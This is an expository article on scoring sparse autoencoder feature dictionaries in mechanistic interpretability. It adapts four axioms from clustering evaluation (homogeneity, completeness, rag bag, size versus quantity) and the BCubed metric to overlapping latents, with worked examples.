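# Axioms for scoring dictionaries of learned features in neural network interpretability

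## Feature dictionaries and the problem of scoring them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the parts of a trained neural network do. Since 2023, one of its main tools has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that breaks the internal states of a language model into a long list of learned components, called a dictionary. Researchers hope that each component stands for one concept, such as "name of a month", so that a person could read off what the model is representing at a given moment. Two SAEs trained on the same model give different dictionaries, and researchers have built many metrics to decide which is better. These metrics often disagree, which raises the question of what a metric must do before anyone should trust its ranking.

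### Activations, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In certain layers each number is the output of a single neuron, but single neurons are usually not the best units to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts like this is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic.

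The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a model to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the model kept the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlap makes one active feature look like faint activity in its neighbours, but this causes little error when features are rare, because they seldom occur together. High-dimensional spaces also have far more room for features, because the number of almost perpendicular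 directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to more than one feature, even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four features, A to D, that never occur together and each indicate a different next token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron is active only for A, and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it is active for either A or B, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

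An SAE gives up on neurons and looks for better units. Its encoder takes an activation *x* and computes a strength for each of *m* latents, where a latent is one learned unit and *m* is usually much larger than the number of dimensions. Most strengths come out as zero. Its decoder holds one direction for every latent and adds the directions up in the proportions that the encoder supplies:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

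Here *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the strength of latent *i* on this token, *d*ᵢ is its decoder direction, *b* is a constant offset and *x̂* is the reconstruction. Training minimises the squared distance between *x* and *x̂* plus a penalty proportional to the total strength of the latents. The distance term ties the latents to what the activation contains. The penalty drives most strengths to zero, so that a few latents account for each token. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* strongest latents. The average number of latents active on one input is called L0. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

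Training uses no labels, so people have to work out afterwards what a latent means, mostly by reading the texts that activate it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, formalize this practice. They treat a human concept as a set of inputs and a latent as the set of inputs that activate it, and ask how well the two sets match. A latent's activation set is then much like a cluster in cluster analysis, except that activation sets overlap heavily, and one token can belong to hundreds of them.

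### How a dictionary goes wrong

An ideal dictionary for a given list of concepts would have one latent for each concept, active exactly where that concept is present. Real dictionaries differ from this in a few recurring ways.

A mixed latent is the SAE's version of the polysemantic neuron. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that is active only on mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles. Anyone who read only the Socrates passages would give it the wrong label. The data can make such mixing hard to avoid. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them.

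Splitting, the opposite fault, divides one concept among several latents. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" latent in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a latent that is active only on apostrophes, but not on all of them, because other latents cover contexts such as "they'll" and "won't". It is debatable whether splitting is a fault. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L", and they think either the pair or a single "starts with L" latent could be more useful, depending on the context.

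Chanin and colleagues are much more concerned about absorption, in which a general latent is inactive on cases that a more specific latent has taken over. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, they found a latent that tracks "starts with S" fairly well but is inactive on the token "short", where a latent for the word "short" is active instead. The sparsity penalty causes this. Let *s* be the direction for "starts with S" and *w* the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" contains *s* + *w*. With one latent per direction, two latents are active at strength 1 and the penalty is 2. If the "short" latent points along the diagonal between *s* and *w*, it can rebuild the same vector alone at strength √2, and the penalty is only about 1.41. They saw the same effect in an SAE with four latents trained on four synthetic features.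 When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only if another was present, the latent for the broader feature was inactive wherever the narrower one occurred.

Duplicates are latents that repeat one another. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) identifies them by their nearly identical decoder directions. For example, two latents for month names would be duplicates if they contributed almost the same vector. Unlike a split latent, which marks out part of a concept, a duplicate adds nothing.

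Dead latents are never or almost never active. *Beyond SAEs* counts a latent as dead if it is active on fewer than one input in a million, whereas *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, counts latents that are inactive across its whole evaluation set. Over a sample of ten million tokens, Templeton and colleagues found that about 2% of latents were dead in the dictionary of 1 million latents, 35% in that of 4 million and 65% in that of 34 million.

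Finally, some concepts have no latent, which is a failure of coverage. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues could find latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. They estimate that a dictionary needs roughly a billion live latents to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. However, a combination of other latents can still represent a concept that lacks its own. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

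Reducing one of these faults tends to worsen another. A larger dictionary has room for rarer concepts, but it also splits more. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs for *SAEBench* and found that absorption got worse with size in every design they tried, though only slightly in one. Comparing two dictionaries therefore nearly always means weighing one kind of defect against another.

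### Scoring without an answer key

No list of a language model's true features exists, as Chanin (2026) points out at the start of *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* With such a list, scoring a dictionary would be fairly easy, because we could match latents to features and count the errors. Researchers haven't even settled what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the last, though they conceded that it is slightly circular.

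So the field relies on proxies. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to guide their work and found none satisfactory. Templeton and colleagues used the training loss, because dictionaries with a low loss tended to be interpretable, but said they had little confidence that this was the best choice. Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which it would fail. An SAE with unlimited latents and an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly and explain nothing, by storing each activation as its own entry. Less extreme cases occur in practice. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test with 3,200 known synthetic features packed into 100 dimensions, in which three SAE designs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth design, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one version of the test,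 so a dictionary that reconstructs well can have good features, but good reconstruction is only weak evidence that it does.

*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) broadly divides these proxies into structural metrics, which test whether the SAE meets its training objective, and functional metrics, which test whether the result is useful. SAEBench, a suite by Karvonen and colleagues that Chanin calls the de facto standard, includes both kinds, in four groups.

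| Group | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered, read alongside L0 | How well the model still predicts the next token when *x̂* replaces *x*, and how many latents that takes |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | How well a language model can predict where a latent is active from a short description of it |
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | How well one latent, or a few, can identify a labelled concept such as sentiment |
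| Concept detection | Feature absorption | How often the main latents for a first letter miss a word that another latent covers |
| Disentanglement | RAVEL | Whether an edit to the latents can move Paris to Japan and leave its language French |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | Whether suppressing some latents removes knowledge of hazardous biology and spares other subjects |
| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting the latents for gender improves a gender-biased classifier of professions |
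| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting the latents for one class harms the detection of that class only |

Karvonen and colleagues decline to merge these into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn concepts at several levels of generality at once, came out slightly behind on reconstruction and well ahead on disentanglement, so researchers would pick a different winner depending on which of the two they looked at. When the suite first appeared, in December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues wrote that "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is".

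Artificial data partly solves the scoring problem because its true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* generates activations from 16,384 features that its designers chose, with hierarchies and overlaps meant to resemble those of a real model. However, a ranking on such data may not fully carry over to a language model.

### What an axiom for a metric is

Researchers can test a metric without knowing the model's true features. If two dictionaries differ in only one respect, and everyone agrees which is better in that respect, the metric must give the better one a higher score. A requirement of this form is an axiom, or constraint, for the metric.

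Zhang and Wang's example gives a pair of dictionaries to compare. Dictionary A contains the latent that is active on both Socrates and Los Angeles. Dictionary B is the same, except that it replaces this latent with two, one active on Socrates and the other on Los Angeles. If both concepts are on the reference list, B is better, and the axiom requires score(B) > score(A). A metric can violate the axiom with a tie, giving A and B the same score, or with a reversal, giving A the higher score. A tie means that the metric doesn't detect this defect and should be used alongside another metric. A reversal is worse, because anyone who selects dictionaries by that metric will be selecting for the defect. Researchers who evaluate clustering algorithms have long used four such constraints (homogeneity, completeness, rag bag, and size versus quantity), but nobody appears to have published the same test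 for interpretability metrics.

The method requires agreement about the pair, and that agreement depends on the list of concepts. Suppose a dictionary has separate latents for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". Merging them repairs a split if the list has the single entry "starts with L", but creates a mixed latent if the list has an entry for each case. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic also depends on the list. Zhang and colleagues discuss an argument by Cammarata (2026) that neurons which look polysemantic often detect one coherent pattern. He interprets a well-known vision neuron that responds to both cats and cars as a detector of a shape they share. That neuron is mixed if the list contains "cat" and "car", but clean if it contains the shape. The list therefore has to be chosen first, and a verdict on a metric applies only to dictionaries judged against such a list.

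The literature has both standards for dictionaries and axioms for the metrics that score them. Zhang and Wang set out five criteria that a good dictionary should meet: no redundant latents, every concept covered, one concept per latent, no dead latents, and few latents active per input. Chanin's five requirements apply to the metrics: a score should follow the true quality where that is known, rise as training proceeds, stay the same when only the random seed changes, separate different SAEs by more than its own noise, and rank them the same way under interchangeable settings. To check the first requirement, Chanin's audit of SAEBench included SAEs deliberately ruined with random weights or a shuffled decoder, and a perfect one built from the known features.

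Those controls also form pairs in which one dictionary is plainly better, but the two differ in almost every respect. Ranking them correctly shows that a metric can distinguish a working dictionary from a broken one. The same metric could still give A and B above identical scores every time it is run.

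## Four constraints on clustering metrics, and BCubed

The four constraints come from research on text clustering, in which a program sorts documents into groups by topic without being given the topics in advance. Researchers score the program's groups, called clusters, by comparing them with categories that people made by sorting the same documents by hand. In the basic version of the task, every document belongs to exactly one cluster and one category. Many metrics can turn this comparison into a number, and in *A comparison of Extrinsic Clustering Evaluation Metrics based on Formal Constraints*, Amigó, Gonzalo and colleagues (2009) wanted a principled way to choose among them. They looked for constraints that are intuitive, that a given metric can be proved to satisfy or violate, and that separate whole families of metrics instead of individual variants.

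### The constraints as pairs of clusterings

Each constraint is an axiom of the kind described earlier, applied to two clusterings of the same documents, D₁ and D₂. D₂ is the better one, so a metric Q must give Q(D₁) < Q(D₂).

For homogeneity, D₁ has a cluster with documents from two categories, and D₂ splits it by category. For completeness, D₁ has two clusters whose documents all belong to the same category, and D₂ merges them.

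The rag-bag constraint concerns documents that belong with no others. Many collections have some, and a "miscellaneous" folder is a reasonable place for them. Suppose a clean cluster contains *n* documents from one category, and a noisy cluster contains *n* documents that are each the only member of their category. D₁ adds another single-member document to the clean cluster, while D₂ adds it to the noisy one.

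The size versus quantity constraint compares two altered versions of a correct clustering that has one cluster of *n* + 1 documents and *n* clusters of two, where *n* is greater than 2. D₁ splits every pair into single documents. D₂ keeps the pairs and removes one document from the large cluster.

In the examples below, each letter is a document, documents with the same letter belong to the same category, and braces enclose a cluster. The last two examples use *n* = 4.

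| Constraint | D₁ (worse) | D₂ (better) |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity | {AAA} {BBB} {AB} | {AAA} {BBB} {A} {B} |
| Completeness | {AAA} {A} {A} {BBB} | {AAA} {AA} {BBB} |
| Rag bag | {AAAAF} {BCDE} | {AAAA} {BCDEF} |
| Size versus quantity | {AAAAA} {B} {B} {C} {C} {D} {D} {E} {E} | {AAAA} {A} {BB} {CC} {DD} {EE} |

Amigó and colleagues tested whether people share these intuitions. They took Spanish newswire stories on six topics and generated random pairs of clusterings for each constraint. Eight volunteers saw only the headlines, in shuffled order, and said whether the first clustering was better, worse or about the same. Each volunteer judged five pairs per constraint, for a total of 40 judgments on each. The volunteers agreed with homogeneity in 37 judgments, completeness in 36, rag bag in 38 and size versus quantity in all 40. Each of the first three constraints had one judgment against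 it, and the rest were undecided.

The agreement is strong, but the test was small and used only one kind of document. The perfect score for size versus quantity is also hard to interpret, because D₁ contains four mistakes and D₂ only one. A volunteer who just counted mistakes would have picked D₂ without any view about large and small clusters.

### Why the common metrics fail

The simplest metrics match clusters with categories. Purity credits each cluster *C*ᵢ with its most common category:

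$$\text{Purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j |C_i \cap L_j|$$

where *L*ⱼ is a category and *N* is the number of documents. Purity penalises mixing and nothing else, so a clustering that gives every document its own cluster scores a perfect 1. All the clusters in the completeness and size-versus-quantity pairs are pure, which makes both pairs ties. The rag-bag pair is a tie too, at 5/9, since the stray document doesn't change the size of the largest category in either cluster. Inverse purity swaps the two roles and credits each category with the largest piece of it that any one cluster holds. One giant cluster then scores 1, and the homogeneity pair becomes a tie.

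The usual compromise is a best-match F measure. For each category *L*, it computes 2|*L* ∩ *C*| / (|*L*| + |*C*|) for every cluster *C* and keeps the highest value. It then averages these values, giving larger categories more weight. Clusters that aren't the best match for any category don't affect the score. In the homogeneity example, the best matches for A and B are {AAA} and {BBB}, so changing {AB} doesn't change the score. The completeness example is a tie for the same reason. *V-Measure* (Rosenberg and Hirschberg, 2007) calls this the "problem of matching" and shows two clusterings with the same F measure, even though one mixes and splits the categories much less. The paper's own metric gives that clustering 0.39 and the other 0.14.

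Amigó and colleagues say that this F measure also fails the rag-bag constraint, but their formula gives the right order, with 0.61 when the stray document is in the clean cluster and 0.63 when it is in the noisy one. The order is the same for every *n* above 1. A two-way version in *Accuracy Evaluation of Overlapping and Multi-resolution Clustering Algorithms on Large Datasets* (Lutov, Khayati and Cudré-Mauroux, 2019) does fail. It averages the best match for each category with the best match for each cluster, which gives 0.641 for the clean cluster and 0.630 for the noisy one. A small change in how a metric takes its average can therefore change whether it meets the constraint.

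A second family of metrics counts pairs of documents. The Rand index, for example, is the share of all pairs that the clustering correctly puts together, because they share a category, or keeps apart, because they don't. Separating a mixed cluster or joining a divided category always corrects some pairs, so this family satisfies homogeneity and completeness. It fails the other two constraints because it gives equal scores to clusterings that they require it to rank. A stray document added to a cluster of *n* forms *n* wrong pairs, whatever that cluster contains. In the size-versus-quantity comparison, breaking up *n* clusters of two loses *n* correct pairs, as does removing one document from a cluster of *n* + 1. The underlying problem is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the cluster's size, so one document missing from a cluster of 100 counts as much as 99 broken pairs.

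Entropy, the third approach, measures how mixed a cluster is by how uncertain we would be about the category of a document drawn from it at random. If a share *p*ᵢ of the cluster belongs to category *i*, the entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, which is zero for a clean cluster. Now add a stray document to a cluster of *n*. Each old share shrinks to *np*ᵢ/(*n* + 1), and the newcomer has a share of 1/(*n* + 1), so the new entropy is

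$$H' = \frac{1}{n+1}\log(n+1) + \frac{n}{n+1}\left[H + \log\frac{n+1}{n}\right]$$

The overall score weights each cluster by its size, so the cost of the stray document is the change in size times entropy:

$$(n+1)H' - nH = (n+1)\log(n+1) - n\log n$$

*H* cancels, so the increase in weighted entropy depends only on *n*. For *n* = 4 it is 3.61 bits in both clusters. Without the weighting, entropy would rise by 0.72 bits in the clean cluster and 0.32 in the noisy one, which is the right order.

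Cluster entropy alone also ignores splitting, but newer metrics in this family add a second term for it. Rosenberg and Hirschberg's V-measure is the harmonic mean of two entropy-based scores, homogeneity and completeness. It handles size versus quantity correctly because the size-weighted entropy of cluster labels within categories totals 8 bits for four broken pairs, but 3.61 bits for one document cut from a group of five. The rag-bag pair is still a tie. The homogeneity scores are equal by the derivation above, and the completeness scores are equal because neither clustering divides any category.

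Pantel and Lin's 2002 metric counts the steps needed to turn a clustering into the correct one, where a step either merges two clusters or moves one document. Amigó and colleagues point out that a stray document always takes one step to repair, so the metric scores both clusterings in the rag-bag pair equally. The metric can also fail homogeneity. In the example above, it gives the cluster {AB} the same score as the separate clusters {A} and {B}, because the first takes two moves to repair and the second takes two merges.

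### BCubed

BCubed, which Bagga and Baldwin introduced in 1998, scores each document separately and then averages. They designed it for cross-document coreference, the task of working out which mentions in different texts refer to the same thing. For a document *e* in cluster *C*(*e*) and category *L*(*e*),

$$P(e) = \frac{|C(e) \cap L(e)|}{|C(e)|} \qquad R(e) = \frac{|C(e) \cap L(e)|}{|L(e)|}$$

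The precision *P*(*e*) of a document *e* is the share of its cluster that belongs to the same category. The recall *R*(*e*) is the share of its category that is in the same cluster. Both count the document itself. Amigó and colleagues explain the two scores by imagining a reader who has found one relevant document and looks through the rest of its cluster. High precision means the reader finds few irrelevant documents, and high recall means the reader finds most of the related ones.

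They prove that BCubed satisfies all four constraints. The proofs for the first two are short. For the first, splitting a mixed cluster by category raises the precision of every document in it to 1, and recall doesn't change because documents of the same category stay together. For the second, merging two clusters that contain only documents of the same category keeps precision at 1 and raises recall, because each document now shares a cluster with more documents of its category.

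For the rag-bag constraint, suppose the stray document starts alone in its own cluster, where its precision is 1. If it is added to a clean cluster of four, the precision of the four original documents drops from 1 to 4/5 and that of the stray drops from 1 to 1/5, a total loss of 4 × 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.6. If it is added to a noisy cluster of four, the original documents drop only from 1/4 to 1/5, and the total loss is 4 × 0.05 + 0.8 = 1. For clusters of *n* documents, the total loss is 2*n*/(*n* + 1) in the clean case and exactly 1 in the noisy one, so the clean cluster has the larger loss, as the constraint requires, for any *n* above 1. The loss is smaller in the noisy cluster because its documents start with low precision, which the stray reduces only slightly.

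The size versus quantity constraint depends on recall. Breaking four pairs lowers the recall of eight documents from 1 to 1/2, a total loss of 4. Removing one document from a group of five leaves four documents at 4/5 and one at 1/5, a total loss of 1.6. For general *n*, the losses are *n* and 2*n*/(*n* + 1). The second is always less than 2 because BCubed averages over documents, which removes the quadratic effect of pair counting.

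Precision alone therefore satisfies homogeneity and rag bag, and gives ties on the other two constraints. Recall alone satisfies those other two, and gives ties on homogeneity and rag bag. Amigó and colleagues combine precision and recall with an F measure, which is their harmonic mean when the two have equal weight. The following table gives scores for the four example pairs, with D₁ first in each cell.

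| Metric | Homogeneity | Completeness | Rag bag | Size versus quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.88, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.56, 0.56 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Inverse purity | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.69, 0.92 |
| Best-match F | 0.86, 0.86 | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.61, 0.63 | 0.79, 0.96 |
| Rand index | 0.75, 0.79 | 0.75, 0.79 | 0.72, 0.72 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| V-measure | 0.59, 0.71 | 0.69, 0.76 | 0.61, 0.61 | 0.88, 0.94 |
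| BCubed F | 0.73, 0.77 | 0.79, 0.82 | 0.66, 0.71 | 0.82, 0.93 |

The failures in this table are all ties, with no reversals.

*Bcubed revisited* (van Heusden, Kamps and Marx, 2024) shows that a BCubed score can never reach zero, because each document counts as a correct member of its own cluster. If the correct answer is one cluster of two documents and a program separates them, the program still scores about 0.67, even though it got everything wrong. Leaving each document out of its own count fixes this, and the paper's repaired version also satisfies the four constraints.

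Van Heusden and colleagues also give an example that shows how little the fourth constraint covers. The correct clusters are {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}. One program splits the pair, and another removes item 5 from the group of three. The first program scores 0.87 on BCubed and the second 0.82, although van Heusden and colleagues think an error in a small cluster should lower the score more. (They average the F measure of each item, whereas Amigó and colleagues average precision and recall first.) The scores on the repaired version are 0.60 and 0.66. BCubed doesn't violate the constraint here, because the constraint only compares one error in a large cluster with *n* errors in small ones. Splitting a pair always lowers summed recall by 1, and removing one item from a larger group lowers it by between 1 and 2. A single split pair is therefore the smaller error under BCubed, and the order changes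 only when two or more pairs are split.

### Are four constraints enough?

Amigó and colleagues write that they have no formal argument that four constraints are enough. Instead they compare their list with earlier ones. Rosenberg and Hirschberg had already listed homogeneity and completeness as goals for a clustering, while the rag bag constraint was new.

Dom proposed five desirable properties in 2001, and Rosenberg and Hirschberg added two. Each property describes how a score should change as a particular kind of error is added to a synthetic clustering. For example, the score should fall as "noise" clusters, whose items come equally from every category, are added. Rosenberg and Hirschberg generated clusterings with five categories and varied the number of useful clusters, the number of noise clusters and the amount of error. V-measure and two other entropy-based metrics had all seven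 properties in every setting. The Rand index and the F measure never responded correctly to extra noise clusters. Amigó and colleagues attribute the failure of pair counting to its quadratic weighting. The number of pairs in a cluster grows roughly with the square of its size, so breaking up a large noise cluster can remove enough wrong pairs to raise the score.

They object that this approach doesn't detect the rag-bag failure of entropy metrics, that each property mixes several aspects of quality, and that researchers can check the properties only by simulation. But they concede that Dom's properties have the advantage of covering intermediate cases, whereas their own constraints describe extreme ones. A metric could therefore satisfy all four constraints and still lack one of Dom's properties.

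In 2003, Meila listed twelve properties of her own metric, the variation of information. This is the entropy of categories within clusters plus the entropy of clusters within categories. Several of the properties make it a true distance, and others concern scaling or how much computation it takes. Amigó and colleagues found nothing in the list that required a fifth constraint, and the variation of information fails the rag-bag constraint.

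In *Systematic Analysis of Cluster Similarity Indices*, Gösgens, Tikhonov and Prokhorenkova (2019) require a constant baseline, an important property that the four constraints leave out. It means that random clusterings should get the same average score whatever the sizes of their clusters. BCubed doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose there are 40 documents in ten categories of four. Giving every document its own cluster results in a precision of 1, a recall of 1/4 and an F measure of 0.40. Putting all 40 in a single cluster results in a precision of 1/10, a recall of 1 and an F measure of 0.18. Neither clustering contains any information about the categories, yet the first scores more than twice as high. This bias could decide a ranking when candidates differ widely in the number of clusters, as dictionaries do in the number of latents.

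Gösgens and colleagues found only five metrics with a constant baseline. Three of them (the adjusted Rand index, the correlation coefficient and an index by Sokal and Sneath) count pairs. The other two, adjusted and standardised mutual information, correct an entropy-based score for chance. None of the five can satisfy the rag-bag constraint. The constraint compares D₁ and D₂, which have the same cluster sizes, the same numbers of right and wrong pairs, and the same mutual information. The five metrics depend only on these quantities, so they score D₁ and D₂ equally.

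Gösgens and colleagues also doubt that size versus quantity should apply everywhere. If an app groups someone's photos by person and lists the largest groups first, the user will notice a mistake in a large group but probably never see one in a small group. Pair counting suits that case because it gives large clusters heavy weight. Gösgens and colleagues agree with Amigó and colleagues about homogeneity and completeness, which they strengthen into a single requirement, monotonicity, that BCubed meets and the best-match F measure doesn't.

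Their experiment at a news aggregator, though only a single comparison, shows that a metric can meet reasonable formal requirements and still give the worse algorithm for a particular use a higher score. They compared two algorithms that group articles into events, first on a small set of articles sorted by hand and then with users. Users preferred the second algorithm, but adjusted mutual information, which has both monotonicity and a constant baseline, scored the first one higher.

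### One score or two

Tiffeau-Mayer (2026), in *External Clustering Validation by the Homogeneity-Parsimony Trade-Off*, argues that a single number is the wrong goal. A clustering should keep categories apart without dividing them more than necessary, and he proposes to report these as two scores. If *C* is the category of a random document, *K* its cluster and *N* the number of documents, the scores are

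$$h = 1 - \frac{H(C \mid K)}{H(C)} \qquad p = 1 - \frac{H(K \mid C)}{\log N - H(C)}$$

Here *H*(*C* | *K*) is the uncertainty about the category that remains once we know the cluster, and *H*(*K* | *C*) is the uncertainty about the cluster that remains once we know the category. Homogeneity *h* is the same as in V-measure. Parsimony *p* replaces Rosenberg and Hirschberg's completeness score, which divides *H*(*K* | *C*) by *H*(*K*), the entropy of the cluster labels. *H*(*K*) grows with the number of clusters, so completeness can understate the harm done by splitting. Parsimony instead divides by the largest value that *H*(*K* | *C*) can take for the given categories, which is the same for every clustering under comparison.

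Tiffeau-Mayer proves that, with this change, refinement (splitting clusters without moving documents between them) never lowers *h* or raises *p*. Completeness has no such guarantee. In one of his examples, V-measure gives 0.56 to a clustering in which every object is alone and 0.23 to a much coarser one. Replacing completeness with parsimony in the same formula changes these scores to 0 and 0.30.

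A pair of scores can also show changes that a single score does not. Tiffeau-Mayer grouped images of handwritten digits with *k*-means, a standard algorithm in which the user sets the number of clusters. As that number increased from about 8 to about 100, adjusted mutual information stayed near 0.5, while homogeneity rose considerably and parsimony fell. Clusterings with nearly equal adjusted mutual information were therefore suited to quite different purposes.

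But reporting two scores doesn't fix the rag-bag problem. Both clusterings in that pair have the same *h*, by the entropy derivation above, and both have *p* = 1 because neither divides a category. They also tie on the versions of the two scores that Tiffeau-Mayer derives from purity and from pair counting.

BCubed precision and recall can serve as the two scores instead. Refining a clustering also moves each of them in only one direction. If a cluster of *n* documents has *a* from some category, those documents contribute *a*²/*n* to the summed precision. Splitting the cluster into parts of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, with *a*₁ and *a*₂ documents from that category, changes the contribution to *a*₁²/*n*₁ + *a*₂²/*n*₂, which is never smaller. Recall can only stay the same or fall, because splitting never brings together documents that were in different clusters. This pair also satisfies the rag-bag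 constraint, but it lacks the convenient zero point of *h* and *p*.

With two scores, one clustering is clearly better only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. This often leaves several candidates, and choosing among them requires deciding how much splitting to accept in exchange for cleaner clusters. Combining the scores into a single number sets this tradeoff in advance. Suppose one clustering has a BCubed precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5, while another has 0.7 for both. With equal weights, the F measure is 0.64 for the first and 0.70 for the second. If precision has a weight of 0.8, the first scores 0.78 and ranks higher. Both versions of the F measure satisfy all four constraints, so the choice of weight has to depend on what the clusters are for.

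## Restating the constraints for features that overlap

The four constraints compare clusterings, so to apply them to dictionaries we need a counterpart for each term. Tokens take the place of documents, and concepts take the place of categories. A latent's activation set takes the place of a cluster. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) defines it as all the inputs on which the latent's strength is above zero:

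$$A_j = \{\, x : f_j(x) > 0 \,\}$$

*SplInterp* (2025) suggests another possible counterpart for a cluster. It treats SAEs as a generalised form of *k*-means and divides inputs into regions according to which set of latents they activate. Regions don't overlap, so the constraints would apply to them unchanged. But with hundreds of latents active at once, nearly every token would be alone in its region, and researchers try to interpret individual latents rather than regions.

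The verdicts here come from worked examples because there is no published test to draw on, though some papers come close to providing one. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) compares pairs of word uses. Its precision is how often two uses that activate the same features have the same meaning, and its recall is how often two uses with the same meaning activate the same features. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) scores SAEs for disentanglement, which is low when a latent predicts every concept equally well, and for a property it also calls completeness.

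### Four pairs of dictionaries

As before, D₂ is the better member of each pair.

In the homogeneity constraint, D₁ has one latent that is active on the tokens of two concepts, and D₂ replaces it with a separate latent for each. The two concepts must have no tokens in common, and no broader concept on the list may cover both. Without the second condition, a good latent for month names would count as a mixture of "March" and "April".

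In the completeness constraint, D₁ has two latents that are active on different tokens of one concept, such as one for January to June and one for July to December. D₂ replaces them with a single latent that is active wherever either was. Here the list must not contain a concept that separates the two parts.

The rag-bag constraint concerns a stray token, whose concept occurs nowhere else in the evaluation data. In D₁ it activates a clean latent, whose other *n* tokens all belong to one concept. In D₂ it activates a noisy latent, whose other *n* tokens belong to *n* different concepts. The case for a "miscellaneous" group is weaker for an SAE, because a stray token doesn't have to activate either latent. But preferring D₂ still makes sense, because a false activation can mislead someone who relies on the clean latent, while nobody could have interpreted the noisy one anyway.

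In the size versus quantity constraint, the correct dictionary has one latent for a concept with *n* + 1 tokens and *n* latents for concepts with two tokens each. D₁ splits each two-token latent into two single-token latents. D₂ keeps them whole but moves one token of the large concept to its own latent. The error in D₂ is a small case of absorption, like the "short" latent that fires in place of the "starts with S" latent. But size means the number of tokens in the evaluation data, so if "short" occurs a hundred times, a hundred tokens move from the larger latent to the "short" latent and the constraint no longer applies.

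In all four pairs, each token activates as many latents in D₁ as in D₂. The constraints therefore don't cover duplicates, which raise the number of active latents, or missing concepts, which lower it. They don't cover dead latents either, since a dead latent has no activation set to split or merge. Real dictionaries also usually differ in more than one respect. For example, Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0.

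### Limits of the analogy

The biggest difference is the amount of overlap. Methods for scoring overlapping clusters come from tasks in which items rarely belong to more than one or two. In Jurgens and Klapaftis (2013), in *SemEval-2013 Task 13*, programs sorted uses of a word by meaning, and a use could have several meanings at once, but the average was only 1.12. A token can activate hundreds of latents, which makes it hard even to say how badly an SAE has split a concept. *AlignSAE* (2025) estimates this from the average activation of each latent on examples of the concept. If *B*ₖ is latent *k*'s share of the total, the effective number of latents is

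$$\exp\left(-\sum_k B_k \log B_k\right)$$

which equals 4 when four latents have equal shares. For an ordinary SAE the result was in the hundreds to thousands per concept. Not all of this is splitting, though, because a latent for some other property of the same text also adds to the total.

Concepts can also nest. If the list has both "starts with S" and "short", every token "short" belongs to both, and a correct dictionary has two latents active on it. Amigó and colleagues treat hierarchies as a kind of overlap because, for example, an article in the subcategory "international culture" is also in the category "international".

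A cluster either contains a document or doesn't, but a latent can be strongly active on one concept and weakly active on another. Such a latent is mixed if the cutoff for counting it as active is zero, but may be clean if the cutoff is higher. *SynthSAEBench* uses zero, like the definition above, so it counts any positive activation the same, however weak.

Latents also have directions and effects, which clusters lack. Two dictionaries can have identical activation sets but different decoder directions, and deleting a latent from each may change the model's output in different ways. In the pairs above, if D₂ merges two latents with different directions, the merged latent has only one direction, so the reconstruction may change too. To test a metric that depends on reconstruction or editing, we have to specify the directions and effects as well as the activation sets.

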